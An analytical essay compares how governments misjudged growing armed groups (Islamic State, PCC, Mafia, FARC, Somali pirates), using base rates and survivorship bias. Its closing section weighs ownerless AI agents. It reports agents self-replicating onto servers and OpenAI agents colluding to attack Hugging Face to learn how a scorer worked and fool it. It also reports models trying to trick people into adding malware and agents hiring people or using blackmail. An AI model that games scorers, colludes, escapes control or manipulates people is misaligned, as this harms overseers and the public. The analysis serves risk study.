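In an interview published in January 2014, David Remnick of *The New Yorker* asked President Barack Obama about the resurgence of al-Qaeda in Iraq, Syria and Africa. Obama compared its affiliates to a "JV team," a school's second-string team, putting on the uniforms of the Los Angeles Lakers, a professional basketball team. Remnick replied that this JV team had just taken over Fallujah. In September, after the group that took Fallujah had also captured Mosul, Obama said he hadn't been referring to that group specifically. *Obama Fumbles 'JV Team' Question* (Kiely, 2014), from FactCheck.org, checked his claim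 against the interview transcript and concluded that the group was among those he had dismissed.

Obama's point was narrower than his critics remember. He distinguished networks that plotted attacks on the United States from jihadists involved in local power struggles, and the Islamic State was then mostly fighting local wars. But a group that wins a local war can become a serious threat.

Four months earlier, Jessica Lewis had described the group in *Al-Qaeda in Iraq Resurgent* (2013) as an effective military organisation that wanted to retake its old territory and govern it. Her report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cited United Nations figures showing more than 1,000 deaths in Iraq in July 2013, the first month with that many since April 2008. In August 2013 a senior administration official said at a briefing that Iraq had averaged 5 to 10 suicide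 bombers a month in 2011 and 2012 and was now approaching 30. The administration therefore had the information but misjudged its importance.

### Denial in São Paulo and Italy

São Paulo's government refused to acknowledge the PCC until the prison revolt of February 2001, when the gang was more than seven years old, according to Dias and Salla's *Organized Crime in Brazilian Prisons* (2013). The state's governor called the gang "a fiction," according to Coutinho's *The Evolution of the Most Lethal Criminal Organization in Brazil* (2019).

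Mingardi's *The role of Intelligence work in the control of Organized Crime* describes how officials denied that the PCC existed, although prison staff increasingly had to negotiate with it. In small meetings, officials said that São Paulo wasn't Rio de Janeiro and that its police could handle a gang. When state legislators raised the subject, the authorities often replied that the opposition had invented it. After the 2001 revolt, police chiefs stopped denying that the PCC existed and began announcing its defeat. One senior officer said the PCC had only one tooth left and the police had broken it, about three years before the group brought São Paulo to a standstill.

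In Italy, the interior minister, Mario Scelba, told the Senate in 1949 that people exaggerated the Mafia, and joked that Sicilians would call any shapely girl *mafiosa*. The state had known that the Mafia was a serious problem since at least the parliamentary inquiry of the 1880s. Officials who doubted only that it was a single organisation had more reason for doubt, because they had little testimony from insiders before Buscetta's, although the police had dismissed that of another insider, Vitale, in 1973.

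### Young groups look alike

The rebel groups that have formed in Uganda since 1986 started so small that a few informers could have ended them, according to Janet Lewis's *How Insurgency Begins*. The Lord's Resistance Army, which later abducted roughly 25,000 children, began by winning people over with songs and friendly conversation. At that stage it looked much like the country's fifteen other rebel groups, most of which soon failed. A widely used dataset on wars dates the group's war from 1993, five years after it formed.

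Whether a government hears about such a group depends on whom villagers talk to. Janet Lewis argues that rumours about rebels travel through families. Where most people belong to one ethnic group, stories that flatter the rebels spread more easily and fewer villagers inform the government than in mixed areas. She considers a state's access to this local information crucial, while other researchers stress its military strength or public services.

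Even violence may reveal little about a new group. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (Lewis and Rangazas, 2025) points out that a group that raids a small police post gets guns and learns how the state reacts. Future rebels and ordinary bandits both want the guns and the information, and neither gains by claiming the attack. A poor government can't pursue everyone, so it often assumes that bandits were responsible.

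Cuba's government was slow to treat Fidel Castro as a serious threat. In early 1957 he had 18 fighters in the Sierra Maestra mountains, where they raided estates, extorted money and burned sugar fields, much as local bandits had always done. An army commander told journalists that "only a band of outlaws" remained there, and the government withdrew the special troops who had been hunting Castro. It made no major effort against him until mid-1958, about six months before he took power. This was more reasonable than it looks now, because the government was also fighting urban guerrillas, who seemed more dangerous.

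The early signs of the PCC were ambiguous too. Dias and Salla counted 11 prison revolts in São Paulo in 1990, 56 in 1993 and 95 in 1997. Much of the increase came before the PCC had spread beyond the prison where it began, so an official in 1995 could reasonably have blamed overcrowding. Mingardi reports that deaths and assaults fell at Carandiru once the PCC controlled it, which could have looked like good management.

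By the end of the 1990s, state officials could hardly claim they didn't know about the PCC. Murders in the state's prisons had risen from 42 in 1996 to 117 in 1999, far faster than the number of prisoners. Outside accomplices carried out 24 armed rescues of prisoners in 1999, compared with two a year in the early 1990s. Newspapers were also writing about the PCC regularly.

### Reasons to look away

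Some officials received help from the groups they failed to notice. Scelba belonged to the Christian Democrats, whose candidates received Mafia votes, although this does not show that he was protecting anyone. Coutinho reports that intelligence agencies in the Brazilian state of Ceará investigated ten mayors and fifty councillors who had received the PCC's support in elections. Mingardi thinks some prison guards must have helped with the revolt of 2001. But neither he nor Coutinho offers evidence that the PCC had bribed São Paulo's leaders in the 1990s, and bribery played no part in Obama's remark.

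Embarrassment probably explains more of São Paulo's denial, since an official who admits that a gang runs his prisons is also admitting that he has lost control of them. Mingardi writes that objective analysis conflicted with the triumphant mood of senior officials, and that the employee who produced it lost out. Officials could also argue that publicity helps a gang. After the 2001 revolt made the PCC famous, so many prisoners wanted to join that it initiated them in groups. This might justify saying little about the gang in public, but not a weak response inside the prisons.

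In São Paulo, knowledge of the PCC was also split among rival agencies. The civil police, military police, prison service, prosecutors and federal police each had an intelligence unit. Their lists of PCC members, drawn up after the 2006 attacks, largely agreed on the top names, but below them the prison service listed important inmates while the civil police listed suspected drug dealers. The 2001 revolt took a long time to organise and must have left traces, yet it surprised the authorities. An analyst in the prosecutors' office drew the first chart of the PCC's structure because one prosecutor had asked for help.

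Merging the agencies might not have been enough. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct warnings. False alarms make leaders more likely to do so. In 1973 Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may cancel the attack.

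In the 1980s, right-wing politicians in São Paulo exaggerated the power of a small criminal group in order to discredit a new approach to running the prisons. According to Mingardi, this episode led to the later habit of blaming the opposition for talk of the PCC.

Betts was writing mainly about governments surprised by other states, sometimes within days. Officials have many more chances to correct a mistake about an armed group that grows for years, so ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the denials in São Paulo and Italy.

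### When early action pays

Suppose a government knows of 50 small armed groups, one of which will become dangerous, but nobody can tell which. Acting early against a group uses 1 unit of resources, and a dangerous group destroys 100 units. If early action always works, acting against all 50 uses 50 units, half of what the dangerous group would destroy if the government waited.

An official who dismissed all 50 groups would be right about 49 of them but would still have chosen the more expensive policy. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and said he had been wrong only twice.

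The official making the decision may leave office before most of the damage occurs. If he expects only a quarter of a total loss of 100 to occur while he is in office, he compares losing 50 by acting now with losing 25 by waiting. Waiting is then better for him, though worse for the country.

The answer can also change if early action creates recruits. Police who raid a harmless group may arrest the wrong people or kill someone, and its members and their relatives may then take up arms. Let $s$ be the chance that early action stops the dangerous group, and $q$ the share of the 49 harmless groups that it makes dangerous. Acting against all 50 then costs

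$$50 + 100\,[(1 - s) + 49q]$$

compared with 100 for doing nothing.

| Harmless groups made dangerous | Cost if action always stops the dangerous group | Cost if it succeeds three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 |
| 1% | 99 | 124 |
| 2% | 148 | 173 |

Even if early action always stops the dangerous group, it has no net benefit if it also turns about one in 98 harmless groups into a dangerous one. That rate is so low that a government cannot easily tell whether its own is higher or lower.

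Early action has sometimes backfired. São Paulo spread the PCC by transferring its leaders, and Coutinho adds that the gang started riots to provoke more transfers. In Iraq, Jessica Lewis warned in 2013 that the army's response to the bombings, which included mass arrests, could widen the rift between the government and Sunnis. Colombia's army attacked Marquetalia in 1964, and the survivors helped to found the FARC, though they might have become dangerous anyway.

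RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Byman, suggests that the best way to stop a young insurgency may be for its own community to police it, since its members know who is involved. The US Government's guide recommends addressing grievances and strengthening moderate opponents. It warns that a crackdown can easily hit legal opposition groups, which are the easiest to find, and leave the insurgents as the only alternative to the government.

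Better information greatly reduces the expected cost in the example. Suppose informants narrow the 50 groups down to ten, with an 80 percent chance that the dangerous one is among them. Acting against those ten costs 10, and the chance of having missed the dangerous group adds an expected 20. If action always stops the dangerous group but makes 2 percent of the harmless groups it targets dangerous, those groups add another 18.4. The total is 48.4, less than half the cost of doing nothing and about a third of the cost of acting against everyone. The numbers are invented, but a government unsure whether to ignore small groups or crack down on them should probably first spend more on finding out which ones are dangerous.

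### Exaggerated threats and hindsight

Governments also exaggerate threats. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) summarises the argument of Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence official, about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Saddam Hussein would probably not attack the United States with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or pass such weapons to terrorists, if American forces stayed out of Iraq. They also did not believe President George W. Bush's claim that Saddam was an ally of al-Qaeda. The exaggeration helped to create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which formed to fight the occupation that followed the invasion.

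Officials also overestimated the Atlantic pirates in 1718 and the FARC in 1998. According to Mingardi, São Paulo's police both prepared for threats that did not exist and ignored accurate information about real ones.

Hindsight also makes the ignored warnings look clearer than they were. After the fall of Mosul, anyone could see that Jessica Lewis's report deserved attention. But in 2013 there were also warnings about other groups in other countries, and to judge fairly how officials responded, we would need to know how many of those came to nothing. Anyone studying the Islamic State, the Mafia or the PCC also already knows that the group grew. Many officials must have correctly dismissed groups that then collapsed, but few people write about those decisions.

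Governments seem slow to accept bad news about a growing group when accepting it would embarrass them or lose them allies. The evidence supports this better than the broader claim that governments "persistently underestimate" such groups. The broader claim fits São Paulo and Italy, where officials denied a group's existence or importance for years after their own staff had evidence of it. It fits the Islamic State less well, because American officials could see the group growing and mainly misjudged what it could do in Iraq. Nobody appears to have counted how often governments underestimate armed groups and how often they exaggerate them, so there is no good basis for saying which mistake is more common.

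## How many armed groups ever become dangerous

Most armed groups fail, but it is hard to establish how often because many failed groups left almost no record.

### Why the usual datasets miss failures

Research on civil war relies on a few lists of conflicts. The UCDP/PRIO dataset includes a conflict only if it caused at least 25 recorded battle deaths in a calendar year. Another standard list, the Correlates of War, requires 1,000. Janet Lewis checked 189 statistical articles on civil conflict published in ten political science journals between 2003 and 2019, and found that 147 used one of these lists or one of two others that also leave out the earliest stage of a conflict.

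Many groups collapse before they kill 25 people. Others operate in remote places where few reporters go, so nobody records the deaths they cause. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* reports that about 42 percent of groups that later fight major wars cause fewer than 25 battle deaths in their first year. If the police had broken up one of these groups during that year, it would not appear in the lists.

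The lists work well for studying how wars develop once they are under way, but less well for finding out why some groups escalate, because most of the groups on them already have.

### Uganda's missing rebels

Uganda was a good place to study failed rebel groups because its broad amnesty law lets former rebels talk openly about what they did. *Initiating Insurgency*, a poster on Janet Lewis's research, describes more than 230 interviews with former rebel leaders, intelligence officers, local officials and residents of areas where rebel groups had formed. Lewis also collected Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002.

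*Kinship and insurgency* (2020) reports on a talk by a researcher who found 16 rebel groups that had formed since the National Resistance Army took power in Uganda in 1986. She called a group viable if it kept a base in Uganda for more than three months with at least 100 troops. Only four did: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other twelve never held a base there for more than a month or two.

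The Correlates of War lists only one of Uganda's 16 rebel groups, the Lord's Resistance Army, and UCDP/PRIO lists seven. Four of the 16 became viable. If all four are among the seven in UCDP/PRIO, a researcher using that dataset would conclude that more than half of Uganda's rebel groups became viable, when the true share was a quarter.

Including the failures also allowed a comparison with the groups that survived. The chance that two residents were of different ethnicities averaged 20 percent where viable groups started, compared with 47 percent where groups failed. Mountains, poverty and nearby borders did not predict where groups formed. Rough terrain may therefore help rebels survive more than it helps them start, although 16 groups are too few to rule out much.

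The true share may be lower than a quarter, because even this search could have missed a few conspirators who gave up before anyone noticed them. The threshold is also low, since a hundred men in a forest camp are far from able to take a city.

Uganda does not seem to be unusual. Janet Lewis later listed 83 armed groups that operated in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32 percent of them appear in the UCDP/PRIO conflict dataset, according to Gjerløw's review of Lewis's book, *How Rebellion Begins* (2012). Lewis argues in the book that weak states monitor so little of their territory that almost anyone can start a rebel group there.

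### Worldwide counts

*Insurgency Formation and Civil War Onset* (Malone 2018) counted 963 armed groups that began violent campaigns between 1970 and 2012, and found that 25 percent became full insurgencies. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone 2024) uses an enlarged version of this data, with 1,198 groups in 1,274 conflicts. A group that fought two governments counts as two conflicts. In 260 of the conflicts, an organised group with political aims fought a campaign that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and in only 78 did the deaths reach 1,000.

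In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) examined what became of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. They counted only groups that used politically motivated violence against noncombatants to spread fear and had at least some command structure. Of the 268 groups that had ended and whose members had mostly given up terrorism, 43 percent had joined the political process, 40 percent had been broken up by police or intelligence agencies, 10 percent had achieved their goals, and 7 percent had been defeated by military force. The other 380 groups were still active or had splintered, with their members carrying on under other names.

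The 10 percent victory rate is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the winners wanted only a change of policy and some did little to bring about their success. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. The winners also made up only about 4 percent of all 648 groups.

The database behind the RAND study recorded only international attacks until 1998, so it probably missed many local groups. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the study also neglects groups in failed or failing states, where the police it recommends relying on may barely exist.

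Such choices can change the results a lot. Terrorism researchers have long repeated a 1992 estimate that 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked it against eight datasets and found first-year failure rates from 25 to 74 percent, with an average of 52. The three datasets with roughly 600 groups had the lowest rates, and the three with more than 2,000 had the highest. The smaller datasets probably missed some short-lived groups. The larger ones may count aliases and cells as separate groups, and they include some drug traffickers.

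Researchers also disagree about how much a group must do before they count it. *Data Collection Methodology*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a dataset that includes an organisation after a single terrorist attack but excludes lone individuals and temporary groups.

| Source | What counts as a group | What counts as escalation or success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
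| Lewis, Uganda | 16 rebel groups formed since 1986 | A base in Uganda for three months with 100 troops | 25% |
| Malone | 963 armed groups that began violent campaigns | A full insurgency | 25% |
| Rubin and Malone | 1,274 pairings of a group and a government | 25 battle deaths in a year | 20.4% |
| Rubin and Malone | The same 1,274 pairings | 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 6.1% |
| Jones and Libicki | 268 terrorist groups that ended | Achieving their goals | 10% |

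Of these outcomes, a war with 1,000 battle deaths a year is probably the closest to state-threatening power, though not the same, which would suggest that about 6 percent of political groups reach it. But a group can hold remote territory or frighten a legislature while killing far fewer people. We can infer little about criminal organisations from these figures, because there seems to be no comparable list of gangs that failed.

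Data on where rebels come from has a similar gap. Braithwaite and Cunningham's *When Organizations Rebel* (2020) traces the parent organisations of rebel groups active between 1946 and 2011, but it covers only groups in the UCDP data, so it can't show which origins made escalation more likely. Malone's broader data show that only about 27 percent of armed groups drew their first members from parties, unions, student groups or other nonviolent organisations, so a government that watches only protest movements would miss most new groups.

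### What the successes can't show

Suppose 1,000 armed groups form and 20 of them escalate. Eighteen of those 20 have a safe haven, and so do half of the 980 that don't escalate.

| | Had a haven | Had no haven |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 18 | 2 |
| Failed | 490 | 490 |
| Chance of escalating | 3.5% | 0.4% |

More than 96 percent of the groups with havens failed. Because 90 percent of the 20 successes had a haven, someone who studied only those 20 might conclude, through survivorship bias, that a group with a haven is likely to become dangerous.

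A haven still matters in this example, because it makes a group almost nine times as likely to escalate. But studying only the successful groups would not reveal this either. If 882 of the 980 failures had also had havens, the chance of escalating would be 2 percent with or without one, and the 20 successful groups would look the same.

The same numbers show how much an official should worry on learning that a group has a haven. Havens are 1.8 times as common among groups that escalate as among those that fail (90 percent against 50), so the odds rise by that factor:

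$$\frac{20}{980} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} = \frac{18}{490}$$

Knowing that a group has a haven raises its estimated chance of escalating from 2 percent to 3.5 percent. If revenue, recruits and a weak state were each as informative as a haven, and all four conditions were independent, a group with all four would have odds of $\frac{20}{980} \times 1.8^4$, or about an 18 percent chance of escalating. That estimate is too high if the conditions overlap, as they did in most of the seven cases.

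Incomplete lists can also make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a dataset includes all 20 successes but only 100 of the failures, and 80 of those 100 had havens because groups without one tended to die before anybody recorded them. Escalation would seem common, at 17 percent. A haven would appear only to double the chance of escalation, from 9 to 18 percent, when the actual increase is almost ninefold.

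Rubin and Malone found that 169 of 328 groups with a foreign sponsor (52 percent) reached 25 battle deaths in a year, compared with 91 of 946 without one (10 percent). Sponsorship may not explain all of the difference, because sponsors prefer groups that already look capable, such as those with experienced fighters or a political wing, and these might have escalated anyway.

Rubin and Malone first predicted escalation from features of the groups and their surroundings that also predict sponsorship, then added sponsorship itself. Given one group that escalated and one that did not, the first model rated the escalating group as higher risk 89.7 percent of the time. Adding sponsorship raised this only to 92.1 percent. They conclude that sponsorship has little explanatory value of its own.

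The paper's own results undercut its claim that sponsorship did not significantly improve the model's fit. Adding sponsorship lowered the model's deviance, a measure of poor fit, by 90.6, and the usual test treats any reduction above 3.8 from one extra variable as significant. So sponsorship does seem to add some information that the other variables don't. But the data do not record whether the sponsor arrived before the fighting grew, so sponsorship may not be a cause. Havens raise the same problem, since a strong group is better able to seize and keep one.

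### Somali piracy, 2005 to 2012

Somali pirates never captured a government, even though they had money, a haven and little to fear from the state. Somalia's central government had collapsed in 1991, and by 2005 gangs on the coast were hijacking merchant ships and holding them and their crews for ransom, often for months, within sight of towns such as Eyl and Harardhere.

*Pirate Trails* (2013), a study by the World Bank, Interpol and the United Nations drugs office, estimated that pirates hijacked 179 ships between April 2005 and December 2012 and collected $339 million to $413 million, or roughly $2 million a ship. An ordinary pirate typically earned $30,000 to $75,000 from a successful hijacking, with a bonus of up to $10,000 for the first man aboard.

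The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, recorded how quickly the business grew and collapsed.

| Year | Attacks by Somali pirates | Ships hijacked | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 217 | 47 | 22% |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |

The gangs were more like business ventures than armies. Investors paid for boats, fuel and guards, and everyone took a share when the ransom arrived. Like the Atlantic crews, they had little reason to stay together after a big success. They also needed permission from clan elders and local militias to anchor. In 2006 the Islamic Courts Union, an Islamist alliance, took control of Harardhere and banned piracy. Attacks dropped until Ethiopian troops drove the alliance from power at the end of the year.

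United Nations monitors accused senior officials in Puntland, a self-governing region in north-east Somalia, of taking pirate money, but bribery alone does not meet the offices test. Al-Shabaab, which grew out of the Islamic Courts, did win territory in the same collapsed state. It wanted to govern and built courts and a tax system to do so. The contrast suggests that a group's aims and organisation can matter as much as its surroundings.

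Foreign navies are the best-known explanation for the pirates' decline. By 2009 the European Union, NATO and an American-led coalition were all patrolling the area, but attacks nearly doubled that year and stayed above 200 until 2011. The patrols mostly pushed pirates farther out into the Indian Ocean, where they used captured ships as floating bases. Navies later became more aggressive, and in May 2012 European helicopters destroyed pirate boats on a Somali beach.

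Shipping companies also made their vessels harder to board by fitting razor wire, sailing faster and building locked refuges for crews, and from about 2011 many hired armed guards. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by almost half in 2011, when attacks peaked, and the number of attacks collapsed the following year. Both declines are what one would expect if better-defended ships made piracy unprofitable. But navies changed their tactics at about the same time, foreign courts were imprisoning hundreds of pirates, and a new Puntland police force was raiding pirate bases, so the figures don't show which measure mattered most.

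Piracy was also very expensive for people with the means to stop it. The World Bank estimated that it cost the world economy about $18 billion a year, hundreds of times what the pirates earned. Somalia remained a weak state while piracy declined. In December 2023 pirates seized the bulk carrier *Ruen*, the first merchant ship they had hijacked in about six years, while navies were focused on attacks in the Red Sea.

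### When a few groups do most of the harm

A low rate of escalation is not reassuring, because the few groups that become dangerous can do far more damage than the others. In Uganda, the war between the government and the Lord's Resistance Army displaced an estimated 1.8 million people, while most of the other 15 groups received little news coverage.

In Rubin and Malone's data, 1,014 conflicts did not qualify as civil wars. If they all stayed below 25 battle deaths a year, their worst years combined caused at most about 24,000 battle deaths. The 78 largest conflicts each caused at least 1,000 in their worst year, or at least 78,000 in total. On that assumption, the largest 6 percent of conflicts caused at least three times as many battle deaths in their worst years as the least violent 80 percent, and probably many more.

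Averages from past cases can also understate how dangerous armed groups are when harm is this concentrated. Suppose that, of 1,000 groups, 980 kill five people each, 19 kill 1,000 each and one kills 100,000. The average is about 124 deaths per group. A researcher who studied 50 of these groups chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of missing the worst one, and would then typically estimate an average of about 24.

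An armed group can succeed even when all similar groups before it have failed. In 2008 RAND put al-Qaeda's probability of overthrowing any government at "close to zero," noting that none of the religious groups that had ended since 1968 had won. That record left out every group still fighting, including the Taliban, who took Kabul in 2021. In December 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a successor to Jabhat al-Nusra, led the offensive that overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. It had broken with al-Qaeda years earlier, so the forecast may still hold for al-Qaeda itself. But a government would have made a serious mistake if the forecast had led it to stop watching al-Qaeda's offshoots.

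The risk rises as a group grows. About 6 percent of the conflicts in Rubin and Malone's data reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year, compared with 30 percent of those that had already reached 25. An official who applies the 6 percent rate to a conflict that has passed 25 deaths underestimates the danger by a factor of five.

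## Whether ownerless AI agents could grow the same way

Nobody has documented an ownerless AI agent, so nobody can estimate how often such agents become dangerous. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself, such as writing software or booking a trip. An agent normally has an owner who pays for its computing and can switch it off, but an ownerless agent would have to buy or steal computing itself.

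### What exists in December 2026

In June 2026, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues considered in *Signals in the Noise* how outsiders might detect an AI agent that escapes and gathers its own resources. They could not check their methods against real cases because nobody had confirmed any. In October, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical.

Later that month, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that was hijacking exposed AI models for cryptomining, which earns digital currency by running calculations. The agent is more likely to be a criminal's tool, since somebody usually collects the currency, though it looks a little like a population of agents that funds itself.

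The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. The standard lists of conflicts omit most of Uganda's rebel groups, and an agent that earned little and broke nothing would also be easy to miss. Bollinger and colleagues note that agents on privately owned machines leave fewer traces for outsiders to find than agents in commercial data centres do.

Agents can already copy AI models onto other servers under easy conditions. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another, openly available model on a vulnerable server in 81 percent of the runs it did not refuse. A smaller model copied itself across three servers in under three hours. The researchers had told the models to do this, the servers had no real defences, and no copy had to earn money to keep running.

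### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, a few of which may have been impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began helping one another cheat.

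*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, but they still expected an automated scorer to reject those answers. Their written reasoning shows that they most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

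According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July.

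These agents belonged to OpenAI, which had built the models, set the task and paid for the computing. They broke its rules to score well on its test, and there is no sign that they were trying to operate independently. Of the seven groups, they most resemble the PCC, which organised inside prisons that the state owned and funded, and whose first major revolt surprised the people in charge.

Still, the agents organised quickly, with more than 50 posting messages within a few hours of the first. An agent with a larger computing budget coordinated much of the work, whereas Atlantic pirates never found a reliable way to combine their crews. Some agents deliberately ended their own test runs to get information for the others. Human groups usually need pay, belief or fear to get such sacrifices from their members, but nearly all these agents were copies of one model, working on similar tasks.

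OpenAI also trains its agents to communicate with one another, so it had partly taught them to cooperate, though it had not intended them to do so across separate tests. The behavior also extended beyond one incident. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that researchers had traced the company's agents to at least 12 more websites.

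### Computing as a safe haven

An ownerless agent's haven would be a computer that nobody was likely to switch off. Companies in many countries rent out computers by the hour, and some hardly check who the customer is. Agents spread across dozens of these companies would have some of the protection that the FARC found in the jungle, since nobody could attack all of them at once.

Every computer has an owner who pays for its electricity and can turn it off. A company that rents out computers can close an unwelcome customer's account in a minute, whereas the Colombian army needed helicopters and years of fighting to reach the FARC. Ownerless agents would be more like the pirates, who depended on harbours that other people controlled and could close.

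The most capable models are also hard to hide. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that they need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing could host them. A five-terabyte model would fill the memory of about eight servers, each containing eight high-end AI chips. Bollinger and colleagues consider a runaway agent's dependence on a few large cloud providers the best single opportunity to detect it, because all its reasoning would have to pass through them.

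Thickstun also said he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that such models could copy themselves to other systems. Air and colleagues had published some evidence four months earlier, but the copied models were small enough to run on one or two chips.

An ownerless agent running on a small model could hide on far more machines than one running on a large model, but it would be less capable, and defenders could use the strongest models to look for it. Small models keep improving, so in a few years one chip may be able to run an agent that now needs a data centre. Defenders' models will have improved too, but that will help only the organisations that use them.

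### Fraud and paid work

An ownerless agent that rented its computing would need a steady income. Crime is the obvious source, though most online crime is less profitable than people think. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to study how criminals were using AI. They found that it gave beginners little benefit and mostly helped with schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt, such as fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

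Hughes and colleagues compare cybercriminals to small start-ups in an unusually harsh market, with no outside investors and nobody to protect them from predatory competitors. Dull work, such as managing customers and turning stolen funds into spendable money, often stops a scheme from growing. An AI agent might do much of this work cheaply, which would remove one of the main limits on growth. The researchers imagine software that does the work of a whole criminal gang for one buyer, but that buyer would own it, so it would not be an ownerless agent.

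An ownerless agent that sold lawful work, such as writing software, would compete with companies that sell equally good or better models and buy their computing in bulk. Competition would push the price of the work towards the cost of running a model, leaving little money for making copies. The agent would have an advantage mainly in work that legitimate companies refuse to do. The FARC had a similar advantage because the ban on cocaine kept ordinary companies out of its main business.

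The best-paid work would therefore also attract the most police attention. Getting paid carries risks too. Banks ask for identity documents. Digital currencies avoid some of these checks, but the exchanges that convert them into ordinary money can freeze an account.

An agent that stole its computing power would avoid much of this difficulty, because it would pay no rent and so need hardly any income. But theft would make its haven less secure, because AI chips are expensive and their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

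### Copies as recruits

The PCC depended on the courts for new prisoners, and the FARC had to find young people willing to live in the jungle. An agent could add a member in hours by copying itself, and the copy would start with all of the original's skills.

But each copy needs a computer to run on, so it adds to the rent from its first day, whereas a guerrilla recruit can live off the land for a while. Recruitment was a separate condition of growth for armed groups, but for agents it mostly depends on the other two conditions, money and a haven.

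Copies also share the original's weaknesses. A security company that captured one could run it repeatedly, learn how it behaves and search for the rest. Palermo's magistrates waited years for an informer as useful as Buscetta, but investigators might learn most of what they needed from any captured copy. An agent could alter its copies to make them harder to recognise, but they might then stop working towards the same goal.

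Ideas about human criminals also may not apply to AI agents. In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Campedelli (2025), who helped build the model of Mexican cartel recruitment, asks whether theories of crime made for people can explain what AI agents do to and with one another. Much of what researchers know about recruitment concerns wages, family ties and the fear of prison, none of which has an obvious equivalent in software.

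### Hiring and bribing people

An agent without a body could pay people to do physical work. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that agents could commit physical crimes by hiring people through freelance platforms. An agent with access to a payment card can already post a job and pay for it. A site called RentAHuman is meant for agents to hire people, although some users call it a scam. One advertisement in February 2026 sought someone to hand a man a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

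The people an agent hires may not know they are taking part in a crime. A courier who delivers a parcel for an unknown client has no reason to suspect that the client is a program, and a courier who doesn't know about the crime may not be guilty of anything. Agents have also tried to use people without paying them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models tried to trick people into adding malware to a real open-source project.

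Bribing officials would be harder. The Medellín cartel backed its bribes with the threat of murder, an approach known as *plata o plomo* (silver or lead). An agent could offer money, but it would have to hire someone to carry out the violence. It could threaten to publish stolen secrets without any help, which might frighten some officials. But unlike a threat of murder, blackmail only works on people with something to hide.

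People hired online would also have little loyalty. Sicilians kept quiet about the Mafia partly because its members were their neighbours and would still be there in ten years. A freelancer who becomes suspicious can report the client and lose only the next payment. An armed group that wants to choose officeholders needs people who will deliver votes or carry out threats year after year, and no AI agent is known to have built such a network.

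### Enforcement across borders

Armed groups grew where the police were absent, corrupt or incompetent. Agents would benefit even in well-run states, because police powers end at the border. An agent that lost its computing in one country could rent more in another whose government was slow to cooperate.

Many organisations are also poorly defended. A company like Google can strengthen its systems quickly, but the Associated Press reports that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix their software. These organisations resemble the Colombian towns that had no police station before 2002.

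Criminal law can also leave nobody responsible for harm caused by an AI agent. Krook explains that the law does not treat an agent as a person, so the agent cannot be guilty of a crime, and the developer and user may not have foreseen what it would do. He suggests making users and developers strictly liable for some harms, meaning liable even if they did not intend them. That might encourage companies to control their agents better, but it could not deter an agent that had already escaped.

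In another respect, states would have an easier task than they had with armed groups, because they could switch off an agent without a trial, a prison or a battle. Retaking Mosul took nine months and killed thousands of civilians, whereas removing an agent from a rented server would kill no one. But if the agent runs on machines that people need for something else, such as a hospital's computers, switching it off could do more harm than leaving it alone for a time.

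### When a population of agents would grow

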